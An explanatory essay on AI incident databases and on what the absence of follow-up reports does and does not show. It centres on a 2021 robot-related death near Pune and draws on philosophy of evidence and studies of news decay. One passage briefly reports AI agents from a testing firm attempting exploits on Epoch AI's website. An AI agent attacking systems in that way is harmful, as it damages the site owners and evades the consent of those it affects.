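# What silence and missing follow-up reveal about AI incidents

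## What AI incident records contain and what counts as follow-up

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms or nearly harms people, property or the environment. For example, a robotaxi strikes a pedestrian, a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot made up, or a scammer uses a cloned voice to take money from a parent. Several public databases collect such events, largely from news articles, so that engineers, regulators and researchers can learn from them. Some entries grow over the years as courts, companies and reporters add information, while others never gain a second source. Follow-up is any later public information about the same event. Silence means that someone searched particular sources and found no follow-up over a stated period.

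The AI Incident Database's entry for Incident 242, *Manufacturing Robot Failure Caused Factory Worker's Death in India*, contains a date of 24 February 2021, a one-sentence description and a link to one news report, The Indian Express' *Injured critically in accident involving industrial robot, factory employee dies* (2021). A 44-year-old welder with 22 years at the company was standing beside a robotic assembly line at a car-parts plant in Chakan, near Pune, when a robotic unit fell on him and injured his head and neck. He died in hospital. His wife filed a First Information Report, the document that opens a police case in India, alleging inadequate safety measures and a possible sensor fault. Police registered a case of death by negligence against five members of staff and began to investigate. The company, Automotive Stampings and Assemblies, said that the man had not been wearing a helmet,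 and that it was looking into the causes and had been supporting his family.

The article left open a criminal case, a company inquiry, and the question of what the company owed or paid the family. More than five years later, the record contains nothing about any of them.

A reader can conclude very little from the record about how the matter ended. It shows that a newspaper reported a death and a police case, and that nobody has added anything since. It does not show that the police dropped the case, or establish that there was a sensor fault. The database's description gives the fault as the cause, but the newspaper calls it only a "possible" snag, based on the widow's complaint. *Driving into danger*, a British Safety Council feature from the same year, puts "Investigations revealed" before the same "possible snag". An investigator may have told the writer something new, but more likely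 people stated the claim with more certainty as they retold it.

The record omits both that feature and Sakshi Post's *Pune Welder Dies After Robot Crashes On Him At Chakan ASAL Plant*, which names the sections of the penal code behind the charges. Both mostly repeat the first story, so the reader loses little. But their absence shows that a report count includes only what people have submitted to the database, and news outlets may have published much more.

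### The three main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation set up to advance it. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review the submissions. The database held 6,173 reports according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), slides by the Collaborative's executive director, Sean McGregor, for a May workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. By mid-November, editors had assigned incident numbers up to 1828, according to the database's front page. Two years earlier, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported just over 750 incidents.

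*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives 1471 as the first incident number assigned after the start of May 2026, so the 6,173 reports average about four per incident. This average is no guide to any particular record, because a notorious case can collect dozens of articles, while Incident 242 has one.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automatic process. Event Registry, a news-aggregation service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, supplies clusters of articles about the same event. Language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and write the titles and summaries. The OECD does not independently verify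 the articles. AIM contains only news for now, but the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, where a good deal of follow-up would appear. The OECD's public list had about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository covers controversies as well as incidents, so a public dispute over an algorithm can qualify. AIAAIC describes itself as an independent, open, public-interest initiative, and it offers its entries as a spreadsheet that anyone can copy. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) derives a taxonomy of privacy and ethics incidents from the repository's cases.

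Paeth and colleagues describe AIM and AIAAIC as indexing public reports similar to the AIID's, by different methods. If reporters stop writing about an event, all three databases lose much of their source material at once. Agreement between them therefore adds far less evidence than three separate searches would, and a lack of new reports in all three is not enough to treat an incident as closed.

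### Incident, report, record and response

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The event is "alleged" because the database's editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. To decide whether a system is implicated, they use a but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

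An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously meets this test, but a robot shutting itself down after detecting its own abnormal movement usually does not, because that safeguard is built in. AIM uses the OECD's definitions, under which an "incident" is an event that led to actual harm and a "hazard" is one that could plausibly lead to it. A near miss may well be an incident in the AIID and a hazard in AIM, which is one reason their totals are not comparable.

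A report is a source document with its own author and date, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, a recall notice or a company statement. The incident record, which the guide calls an incident ID, is the database's entry for the event itself. It contains a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and the names of those who allegedly built the system, used it or were harmed by it. Many reports can be attached to one record. A lawsuit over an event that already has a record belongs in that record, not a new one.

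An incident record can carry the date of a news article instead of the date of the event, which affects how long the incident appears to have been silent. Incident 1374, which also has a single report, concerns a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital that nearly led to harm. According to the editor's note by the AI Incident Database (2026), the episode took place "a few years" before Scientific American described it, so the record carries the article's publication date, 17 February 2026. The silence is months long if counted from that date, but years long if counted from the event.

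A response is a concrete action that someone takes because of an incident. Atherton and McGregor sort responses into containment (such as suspending a system), correction, investigation, accountability, redress for the people harmed, and changes in governance. A general policy announcement counts only if it is tied to the incident or to a defined group of incidents.

Response and follow-up overlap, but either can exist without the other. The Chakan police had opened their case before the first article appeared, so opening it was a response but not follow-up. A company that retrains its staff after an accident has responded, even if the public never hears of it. A reporter who finds a second victim a year later has produced follow-up that contains no response. The OECD's AIM has a separate label, "Complementary Information", for items that update or respond to a past incident.

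### Who would publish the follow-up

Different institutions publish different kinds of follow-up, and most have no duty to send it to an incident database. For the death in Chakan, the possibilities would be roughly these.

| Follow-up | Who would publish it | What it would be for Incident 242 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or retraction | The outlet that ran the story | The newspaper amends its account of the accident |
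| Company post-mortem | The company that built or used the system, or the party it harmed | The plant's owner releases the results of its inquiry |
| Recall or suspension | The manufacturer, a safety regulator or a local authority | The robot's maker withdraws or modifies the model |
| Official finding | A regulator, labour inspector or accident investigator | An inspector reports on the sensor and the safety measures |
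| Lawsuit or criminal charge | The claimant or prosecutor, and the court through its docket (the public list of filings in a case) | Prosecutors take the five employees to court |
| Settlement | The parties, if they choose to, or a court that has to approve it | The family and the company announce an agreement |
| Verdict or sanction | The court | A judge convicts or acquits |

Organisations that publish incident reports release what they know and what suits them. In late October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI wrote the report held in the AI Incident Database. It named no models or developers because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. A reader who wants to know would have to find out from Trajectory Labs, since Epoch AI may never publish that information.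 In other cases, the first public account comes from an institution that has patients or residents to inform. Weill Cornell Medicine published a notice to patients about the unauthorised use of health information in a radiology study, and the Japanese city of Toyooka announced on its website that it was suspending a self-driving bus.

Sometimes the first report already contains the follow-up. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that had used voice-changing software on victims since 2022, and the report on the AIID's front page is a news story about the indictment. Several of the titles that Atherton lists also include an outcome. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after a vehicle struck two pedestrians, and lawyers in a case against Overstock received sanctions over AI-generated citations. A record with a single report of this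 kind may be nearly complete. Incident 242 also has only one article, but that article is almost entirely about things that had just begun. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to whether a matter is closed, and it helps to read the report for what was still unfinished.

### Five histories behind the same record

At least five different histories would leave Incident 242 looking exactly as it does now.

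An incident may have no follow-up reports because nothing more happened, which is easy to believe in some cases. In June 2026, an apparently AI-generated Facebook poster falsely declared the Kannada film actor Doddanna dead, and there was perhaps little left to report once people knew he was alive. It is harder to believe that nothing more happened after a death with a police case against five people, since an official has to make a decision even if no one is prosecuted.

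The first report may have been wrong, possibly about the detail that put the event in an AI database. The Indian Express article never mentions artificial intelligence. It describes an industrial robot and a suspected sensor, and the welder may have died because of poor maintenance or a missing barrier around an ordinary programmed machine. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise a record when later reporting undermines its premise, and to reclassify or remove it if the AI claim no longer stands. Editors can do this only if somebody publishes later reporting, and readers can't tell an undiscovered error from a sound report. Paeth and colleagues add that it may be impossible to establish what caused an incident, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the system, and because companies can lose or fail to keep the logs that would help.

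Silence may also mean that the matter is still pending, as with Toyooka's bus. On 9 November 2026, the day the service began, the bus hit a stone wall while swerving to avoid an oncoming vehicle. No passengers or crew were injured. In its notice, the city said the cause was unknown and promised to announce the cause and the date of resumption once they were settled. A few weeks of silence after such a notice mean very little, though several years would be odd. The Chakan article includes no such promise, only statements from the police and the company that they were investigating, and a criminal case can stay open for a long time without producing any news.

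The matter may have ended privately. The company said it was supporting the family, and the two sides could later have signed a confidential settlement, which ends a legal claim and keeps its terms secret. The record contains no evidence either way. Some settlements do become public. At a science museum in Hubei, China, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. The summary in the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) mentions a settlement between the family and the museum's operator but gives no terms. If they had kept the settlement private, the record would have ended with the injury.

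Finally, the outcome may be public but missing from the record. A court near Pune could have delivered a judgment, and a Marathi-language newspaper could have reported it, without anyone submitting either to the AIID. The databases' rules make this quite possible, because the AIID treats notes on later developments as optional and AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The record also depends on what editors look for. Atherton found a group of incidents from Kosovo in 2026 by searching local coverage and working backwards in time. Local outlets had reported them, but media abroad had given them little or no coverage. Without that search, Kosovo would have seemed to someone reading only the database to have few or no incidents.

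More than one of these histories can be true of the same incident. A payment to the family would not by itself close the criminal case in Chakan. That case could still be pending today, and the company could have finished its inquiry in 2021 without publishing the result. It is more useful to look for the outcomes of the criminal case, the inquiry and the compensation separately, wherever each would have been published, than to ask whether the incident as a whole ended quietly.

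## When silence is evidence that nothing more happened

If a reader searches for the outcome of the criminal case in Chakan and finds nothing, how much they learn depends on how likely the search was to find an outcome if there had been one. People often reason this way. They know the Eiffel Tower is still standing, for example, because they would have heard if it had collapsed.

The Eiffel Tower example comes from an op-ed in the Illinois Times by Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, who calls such reasoning the "no news shortcut". Goldberg also describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, saying he would have heard about it by now if it were true. Poverty had fallen sharply, but news outlets had given it little coverage.

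Logicians call an inference from missing evidence an argument from ignorance, and textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. A claim can be false without anyone being able to know it, so it isn't true just because nobody has refuted it. But as Kallestrup (2016) points out in *Knowing from not knowing*, the inference is good when people would have known if the claim were false. It is hard to tell when this condition holds, a problem Goldberg took up in several works, including *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (Goldberg, 2011). In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) credit Goldberg with the first systematic account of when a lack of evidence justifies a belief.

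### Goldberg's five conditions

Goldberg's account sets five conditions for drawing a conclusion from silence. There must be a source that would find out about the matter (source existence). The source must be reliable at discovering and reporting such things (reliable coverage) and must have had enough time to do so (sufficient interval). It must have reported nothing (silence). Finally, the person drawing the conclusion must be someone a report would have reached (receptivity). If all five conditions hold, Goldberg considers the resulting belief reliable enough to count as knowledge, provided it is also true. If any condition fails, the belief may still be true, but it needs other support.

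The conditions apply to one claim at a time. For the welder's death in Chakan, a reader might reason that if a court had convicted any of the five employees, the conviction would have been reported by now. For the self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka in November 2026, the reader might reason the same way about the cause of the crash.

Both claims pass the test of source existence, because a court knows whom it has convicted and the city of Toyooka is investigating its own bus. A private payment to the welder's widow might not pass. Only the two sides and their lawyers need to know of it, so there may be no source whose silence could count as evidence.

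The Chakan inference has trouble meeting the condition of reliable coverage. The Indian Express reported the death, but that doesn't mean it follows prosecutions over factory accidents through to the verdict. According to Goldberg's op-ed, the shortcut assumes that the facts are easy to observe and that competent reporters would succeed in publishing them. The op-ed adds that many people still expect a level of local coverage that no longer exists, because so many local outlets have closed. A reader can check this condition to some extent by looking up other factory deaths around Pune and seeing whether the newspaper reported how those cases ended. If it regularly did, its silence about this one is some evidence that nothing more happened. The Toyooka inference meets the condition much better, because the city promised in writing to announce the cause.

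However, the Toyooka crash is too recent for silence to be good evidence that nothing more happened, because less than four weeks had passed by 5 December 2026. More than five years have passed in the Chakan case, which is probably long enough for a company inquiry to finish, though perhaps not for a slow criminal trial. A longer silence is stronger evidence, but only if the source would eventually report any further developments.

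A reader who looks only at the incident record can misjudge whether the silence condition is met. The record for Chakan omits some press coverage, so the reader also has to search the news before concluding that the press reported no outcome.

Receptivity depends on the reader. A Marathi speaker in Pune who follows the local courts might well have heard of a conviction. Someone in London who reads only the AI Incident Database would not hear of it unless someone else submitted a report. The same silence can therefore justify the first reader, but not the second, in believing that nothing more happened.

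The lack of news therefore gives the reader in London little reason to think that no court has convicted anyone in Chakan. Very few developments in AI incidents would be reported as widely as the collapse of the Eiffel Tower. If a robotaxi had killed a prime minister, people almost everywhere would know within hours, so hearing nothing for a day would be good evidence that it had not happened. The result of a labour inspection at a car-parts plant is much more like conditions in a local prison, one of Goldberg's examples of something a person's preferred news outlets might never report.

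### Replies to Goldberg

Philosophers who have responded to Goldberg mostly refine his account. Pedersen and Kallestrup merge source existence, reliable coverage and sufficient interval into a single "Epistemic Coverage Condition". They also discuss Axel Gelfert's proposal to require "epistemic penetration", meaning that evidence must spread beyond the source that first picks it up. For example, a national news agency may rely on a global one, which relies on a reporter in the field, and the news can fail to get through at any stage. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree that such spread is necessary, but hold that their condition already implies it.

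For AI incidents, how far the news spreads deserves separate attention from whether anyone reported it. Local outlets in Kosovo had reported the incidents that the AI Incident Database's editors found there in 2026, but the news had not spread widely.

A person can also have many sources that all miss the same thing. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, and who hears about every development in opera and avant-garde art but may entirely miss the country's slide into fascism. Nguyen calls a network with such gaps an epistemic bubble, and stresses that the flaw lies in the network rather than in any of its members. Someone who follows AI incidents through the English-language technology press could miss court cases in India in much the same way. Adding more sources of the same kind makes the reader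 more confident without filling the gap. Nguyen, borrowing from Wittgenstein, compares this to reading a second copy of the same newspaper to confirm the first.

Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. Their argument applies when, for a high proportion of claims in a field, a person relying on a source has evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. A lack of good evidence for one of those claims is then good evidence against it. The argument seems right, but it helps only in fields with coverage that good. Coverage may be good enough for crashes of large airliners, but it almost certainly isn't for the legal aftermath of injuries from industrial robots.

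Readers may be unable to tell from the inside which kind of field an incident belongs to, as Levy (2026) points out in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*. Whether a belief has coverage depends on facts about the sources and how news circulates, and people can be wrong about both. A person who wrongly assumes good coverage may feel no different from one who is right. Outside checks are therefore valuable, such as testing a newspaper on cases whose outcomes are already known. Kallestrup also says that a person can gain knowledge from ignorance by knowing independently that the news would have arrived.

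Levy also extends the account to errors that nobody has corrected, which matter for incident reports, though his own subject is scientific expertise. Hrishikesh Joshi had argued that laypeople can trust experts only if experts answer even bad objections in public. Levy replies that laypeople could not judge the answers any better than the objections. He argues that they can instead rely on experts to have dealt with any good objection by now. This works only if experts take up objections worth answering, they change their minds when an objection is good enough, and news of the change reaches the public.

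A reader who trusts an old incident report because nobody has corrected it relies on a similar chain. Someone would have had to notice the mistake, the outlet would have had to publish a correction, and the correction would have had to reach the reader. For the "possible" sensor fault in Chakan, each of these steps is doubtful. Levy concedes that news coverage is unreliable for fine details and for subjects of little public interest. For instance, a video might claim that doubling carbon dioxide warms the climate by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees instead of 2.5 to 4. A viewer could not dismiss this claim because it was missing from the news, since the media would be unlikely to report so small a revision. Most newspapers would consider which component of a robot failed a similarly minor detail, but it may determine whether the event belongs in an AI database.

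In *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, Hundleby (2021) draws on the study of argument to treat Goldberg's account as a special case of Douglas Walton's view that the norms of a dialogue determine when participants may treat a question as closed. In reasoning from coverage, people consider together what they would have heard if a surprising claim were true, and dismiss the claim on that basis. This involves so little dialogue that it is at the limit of what such norms allow.

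A company spokesperson who says "if anyone had sued us, you would know" invites listeners to drop the question before anyone has asked where a lawsuit would have appeared and who has looked there. Hundleby notes that Walton considers it a fallacy to treat such a presumption as definitive proof. Patrick Bondy responds to Hundleby in a 2026 article in *Informal Logic*, examining how well these arguments work inside epistemic bubbles.

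People sometimes have reason to close a question even when contrary evidence would not have reached them. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are cogent in this situation, and that theories of knowledge alone cannot explain why. A court that acquits for lack of proof seems to be an example, since it need not believe that evidence of guilt would have surfaced. Likewise, the editor of an incident database may reasonably stop checking a record after some years to spend limited time on others. A later reader should not mistake that decision for a finding that nothing more happened.

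### Bayes' rule for silence

Goldberg's conditions are either met or not, whereas most searches for follow-up give a reader some reason to expect news and some reason not to. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, allows for such degrees. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, apply it to silence, building on work by Harris, Corner and Hahn. For two competing explanations, A and B:

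odds of A against B after the silence = odds before the silence × (chance of silence if A is true ÷ chance of silence if B is true)

Silence favours A over B only to the extent that it is more likely under A. If it is equally likely under both, the odds don't change. Young and colleagues use Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to see from Earth. Observers would have no evidence of the teapot whether or not it was there, so their lack of evidence doesn't help them judge whether it exists.

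Silence is evidence that nothing more happened only if silence would have been less likely had something happened. We would expect silence if nothing more happened, but we would also expect it after a confidential settlement. Goldberg's conditions bear on the chance of silence if there was something to report. Poor coverage, a short interval or a reader whom the news would not reach all raise that chance, and so weaken the evidence.

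### An invented example

This incident and all its figures are invented. A warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm, one newspaper reports it, and no further news appears for 18 months. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that exactly one of three things happened after the article: nothing more, a confidential settlement, or an official outcome that was made public, such as a regulator's finding or a court judgment.

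| | Nothing more happened | Confidential settlement | Public official outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any silence | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of 18 months' silence | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| Probability after the silence | 63% | 27% | 10% |
| Chance that a docket search finds no lawsuit | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Probability after the docket search | 82% | 15% | 3% |

Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of silence beneath it gives 0.475, 0.20 and 0.075, which add up to 0.75. Dividing each product by 0.75 gives the probabilities in the third row.

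A year and a half without news lowers the probability of a public outcome from 25% to 10%. The probability of a settlement rises slightly, from 25% to 27%, because it gains part of the probability that the public outcome loses. "Nothing more happened" was twice as likely as a settlement before the silence and is about 2.4 times as likely after it, so the reader has learned very little about whether someone paid the worker to keep quiet.

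The reader then searches the docket of the court where the worker would probably have sued, and finds no lawsuit. Multiplying again gives 0.4275, 0.08 and 0.015, or about 82%, 15% and 3%. A docket search can turn up some settlements because they end a lawsuit already on file, and the filing can stay visible even when the terms are secret. The 40% mainly represents claims that the parties settle before anyone sues.

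A docket is also closer to a complete list than a newspaper is. The chapter *Arguing from Ignorance* gives two conditions under which it is rational to argue from a lack of evidence: an extensive search and a "closed world assumption", which means treating whatever is missing from a body of information as false. That assumption is often reasonable for lawsuits in one court, but never for a news archive, since no newspaper tries to print everything that happens.

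Multiplying the two sets of chances assumes that the searches are independent under each explanation. If there was a settlement, for example, an empty docket must be equally likely whether or not the newspapers were silent. This is probably not quite true, because reporters find stories by reading dockets, so an incident that never reached a court is also less likely to reach the news. In the extreme case, no incident with an empty docket would appear in the news. The news search would then add nothing to the docket search, and the result would be 75%, 17% and 8%. The explanations stay in the same order, but treating overlapping searches as independent overstates the evidence.

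Changing a single input can also change the answer a great deal. If the only outlet likely to report a public outcome has closed, the chance of silence after one might be 90% instead of 30%. The probability of a public outcome then stays at 25% after eighteen months of silence. If nearly all such claims settle before anyone sues, the chance of an empty docket after a settlement might be 80% instead of 40%. The final probability of a settlement is then 27%, and the docket search provides almost no information about whether one occurred.

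The starting probabilities matter just as much. After a death that led to a police case, a reader might start with 20% for "nothing more happened" and 40% for each of the other two explanations. With the original chances of silence, 18 months without news would change these to about 30%, 51% and 19%, making a confidential settlement the most likely explanation. The example also leaves out some real possibilities, such as a case that is still pending. A pending case usually produces silence too, so including it would lower the probability of "nothing more happened".

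### When the silent source has a motive

The silence discussed so far came from newspapers and courts, which mostly have no stake in the answer. A company that could clear its own name with a sentence does have a stake. Young and colleagues modeled what people infer when such a source does not answer a question, and tested the model in two experiments.

In the model, an unbiased source says what it believes. A strongly biased source says what it wants people to believe if it believes this itself. If it believes the opposite, it lies when accuracy matters little and stays silent when accuracy matters a lot, for example because lying is illegal. A source that knows nothing about the matter has no belief to report and also stays silent if accuracy matters. So if a biased, well-informed source has the chance to speak but stays silent, it probably believes the opposite of what it wants people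 to believe.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited British adults online and kept the answers of 325 of them. Each participant read eight short dialogues in which a politician in an unnamed country ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. The question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The questioner asked either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, which the politician would want to confirm, or whether they had worsened its debt, which the politician would want to deny. Participants rated what a person hearing about the exchange should believe, on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate group of 49 people estimated how biased, expert and constrained such politicians would be,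 and the researchers used these estimates as inputs to the model.

Participants took silence as evidence against whatever the politician would have liked to say. They drew a stronger conclusion when the silent politician was the finance minister, and when the question came in parliament. The model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variance in the average ratings across the eight dialogues. The fit is impressive, but it covers only eight averages and does not show that each participant reasoned in the way the model describes. The researchers also compared individual answers with individual predictions and found no significant difference in the pattern. Taking this result as support for the model is also an inference from an absence, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to detect a real difference.

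The results of the second experiment, which the researchers had run first, fit the model less well. A programming error excluded participants at random, leaving 939 of an expected 1,696 ratings, from 185 people. Participants read about Keith, who said nothing when someone asked him whether his colleague Carl had committed some misconduct, such as embezzling money or faking an illness to go on holiday. Keith was either Carl's close friend or his enemy, and either worked with him every day or rarely saw him at work. He was asked either at an official enquiry or at a company party.

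When Keith was a friend, the results matched the model. His silence made Carl look guilty, especially if Keith worked with Carl and the question came at the enquiry. An enemy's silence made Carl look less guilty than a friend's did, as predicted. But the model also predicted that an enemy's silence would help Carl most when Keith knew his work well and was speaking at the enquiry, and it helped more when Keith rarely saw him or was at the party. Young and colleagues suggest that participants expected even an enemy to hesitate before getting a colleague into trouble. The researchers have not yet found a version of the model that includes this loyalty and reproduces the results.

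On this account, if a manufacturer ignores a regulator's direct question about whether its robot caused an injury, people have some reason to think the robot did. Young and colleagues make an exception for sources with a genuine reason not to speak, such as ongoing legal proceedings. The exception could cover a large share of serious AI incidents, and companies have other reasons to keep quiet. To take invented figures again, if a company at fault would stay silent 80% of the time and a blameless one 40%, silence doubles the odds that the company was at fault. If lawyers advise almost every company to say nothing, and the figures become 95% and 90%, silence barely changes the odds.

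In both experiments, somebody had asked the source the question directly, but the public record of an AI incident often contains no sign that anyone did. The owner of the Chakan plant answered reporters in 2021, and there is no record that anyone has asked it about the accident since.

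## How news coverage of an incident ends

When the welder died in Chakan, reporters had a death, a police case and a company statement to write about. A month later they probably had nothing new to report. Coverage of most accidents and crimes fades at about this point, long before courts and investigators finish, so a case can still be open after the press stops covering it.

### Why reporters stop

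An incident's novelty is the first thing to fade. According to TheWrap's *Mass Shootings and Media*, coverage of a Minneapolis shooting that killed two young children began to dwindle the same night, partly because such attacks have become familiar and partly because other national news competed for coverage. AI incidents lose their novelty in the same way. The fiftieth lawyer to cite court cases that a chatbot made up may not get an article, because the story is no longer a novelty.

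Editors then move reporters to newer stories. A reporter who means to return to the old one needs an occasion, ideally one with a date, such as a hearing, a verdict or the release of an official report. The Chakan article mentions no such date. A court could have set one later, but a reporter would have had to keep asking to learn of it.

Follow-up reporting takes staff, and newsrooms often lack the resources to follow every criminal case past the arrest, particularly without a high-profile trial. Poynter (2021), a journalism institute's website, notes that a short crime item may be a news organisation's only mention of a case.

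The Associated Press (AP), which supplies stories to thousands of outlets, says it picks up some minor crime stories from its member newspapers because they are "odd", and usually does not report how the cases end. Daniszewski explains in *Why we’re no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories* that the AP stopped naming suspects in these briefs because it might never learn that prosecutors had dropped the charges. The policy is fair to suspects, but it makes follow-up harder to find, because a reader usually needs a name to search a docket. Many AI incidents are odd in the same sense.

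### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs described a similar rise and fall for whole public issues in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972). In the first stage, a problem worries some experts, but the public has hardly noticed it. Dramatic events then bring alarm and enthusiasm for solving the problem. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, their interest gradually declines. Finally, the issue enters what Downs, as quoted by Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

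Downs was writing about broad issues such as pollution, and a single incident is only one episode in such an issue. Public concern about self-driving cars can grow for years while people forget a particular crash. Critics have also objected that he overlooked how new institutions can sustain attention. But his last stage fits many incidents well. They return to the news briefly when a trial opens or a similar accident happens, and then drop out again.

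*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea against the activity of US government organisations, which peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. Officials who act just after the peak announce their decisions to a shrinking audience. For a single incident the delay can be far longer, since an investigation or prosecution may take years.

### How fast coverage falls

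*Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (Lugos and Gruppi, 2026) measured how news coverage declined after 12 events in the United States between 2019 and 2025. Six were disasters, such as the Maui wildfires, and six were attacks, such as the school shooting in Uvalde. The researchers collected 126,602 articles from 4,161 websites, published from a week before each event to 30 days after it, and separated those about the event from other local news. For each day, they calculated the share of the event's articles that had appeared.

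Coverage peaked on the fifth day, at about 8% of the articles for disasters and 9% for attacks, and returned to the 3% baseline after 10 days. Articles still appeared at that ordinary level. The method also picked up some general crime and weather stories, so a few of the "event" articles appeared before the event. The data stop at 30 days, when most courts and investigators have hardly started.

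Other measurements show coverage fading at a similar speed. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, compared coverage of an earthquake in Nepal with coverage of a cyclone in Vanuatu. Both fell exponentially from their peaks and levelled off around day 14. The two curves had a correlation of 0.91 over 30 days, where 1 would be a perfect match. They differed mainly around day 17, when a second earthquake struck Nepal and coverage surged again.

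Salon (2010) followed New York Times stories about Hurricane Katrina, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti for 90 days each. Coverage of all three peaked quickly and then declined, in Haiti's case to perhaps one story a day. Readers lose interest at about the same rate. Owen (2019) reported on a project by Google Trends, Axios and the design firm Schema, which found that Americans searched for some of the biggest stories of 2018 for only about seven days.

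In *100 Days of Gushing Oil*, the Pew Research Center called most disasters "one-week wonders", after tracking US news for three and a half years. A 2007 bridge collapse took up only 6% of news space in its second week and had left the top ten stories by its third. The 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, by contrast, filled 22% of news space over 100 days, because oil kept flowing and there was something to report every week. The Haiti earthquake was among the top five stories for four weeks, but its share had fallen from 41% to 3% by the sixth.

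Coverage seems to last as long as new developments arrive close together. Most AI incidents produce one development at the start and perhaps another a year or two later, by which time no reporter is assigned to them. They also get much less coverage at their peak than the events in these studies, which were all large and in some cases killed thousands of people. An incident like the one in Chakan, with only a handful of articles, has too few to measure how coverage declines, and the coverage may last no more than a week.

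### How often outlets report the outcome

A newspaper could stop covering a case for two years and still report the verdict. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *How the Houston Chronicle's Coverage of Bond Misinforms the Public* (2022) gives some idea of how often a newspaper reports the outcome. The Center analysed 499 articles that the Houston Chronicle published from 2015 to 2021 about bond, the system for releasing defendants before trial. Of these, 219 were about people accused of new crimes while out on bond, and 196 of those (89%) concentrated on the accusation rather than the outcome.

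The Center also looked up the 270 criminal charges mentioned in the articles. Prosecutors or courts had dismissed 83 of them, 49 had ended in a guilty plea or a verdict, and 10 had ended in some form of deferral. The other charges included 120 that were still open. Dismissals made up more than half of the 150 charges that were no longer open.

The Center campaigns for bond reform, and people rearrested on bond are not typical defendants. The 89% also counts articles rather than cases, and the Chronicle had no outcome to report for charges that were still open, so the figure overstates how often the paper ignored an available outcome. Individual cases are better evidence. The Chronicle ran two nearly identical stories in June 2017 about a man accused of aggravated assault, and never mentioned him again. Prosecutors refiled the charge as murder in 2018 and dropped it in 2019 because they lacked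 witnesses. The paper did follow a drunk-driving case through to conviction, but the victim was a police officer, and the Center describes such thorough coverage as an exception.

A conviction at trial happens in open court on a known date, while a dismissal may be a single page in a file. If newspapers are more likely to report convictions, then silence after a criminal charge makes a conviction somewhat less likely, relative to a dismissal or a case that is still open. This shifts the odds a little for the five employees in Chakan, and less if the local press rarely reports either outcome.

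### When attention moves to other kinds of incident

News coverage also shifts between kinds of incident. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the media reports in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others rise and fall.

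These are shares of a changing total, so a theme can be "declining" in the OECD's sense while newspapers write more about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 reports one year and 150 of 3,000 the next. The number of privacy reports has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 10% to 5%.

A drop in the number of reports is not good evidence of less harm. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), three students, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, grouped the reports in the AI Incident Database by their wording. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Reports about robots then fell sharply, and by 2019 the focus had moved to systems that affect more people, such as predictive policing. The students describe this as a shift in journalists' focus, and think it probably happened because companies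 and governments were using machine learning more widely. They also found fewer reports in 2022, but attributed this to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

The welder in Chakan died in 2021, after press interest in robot accidents had passed. The same death in 2016 might have attracted a technology reporter who kept in touch with the family, though that is impossible to know. An incident's chances of follow-up probably depend partly on which topics interest reporters when it happens.

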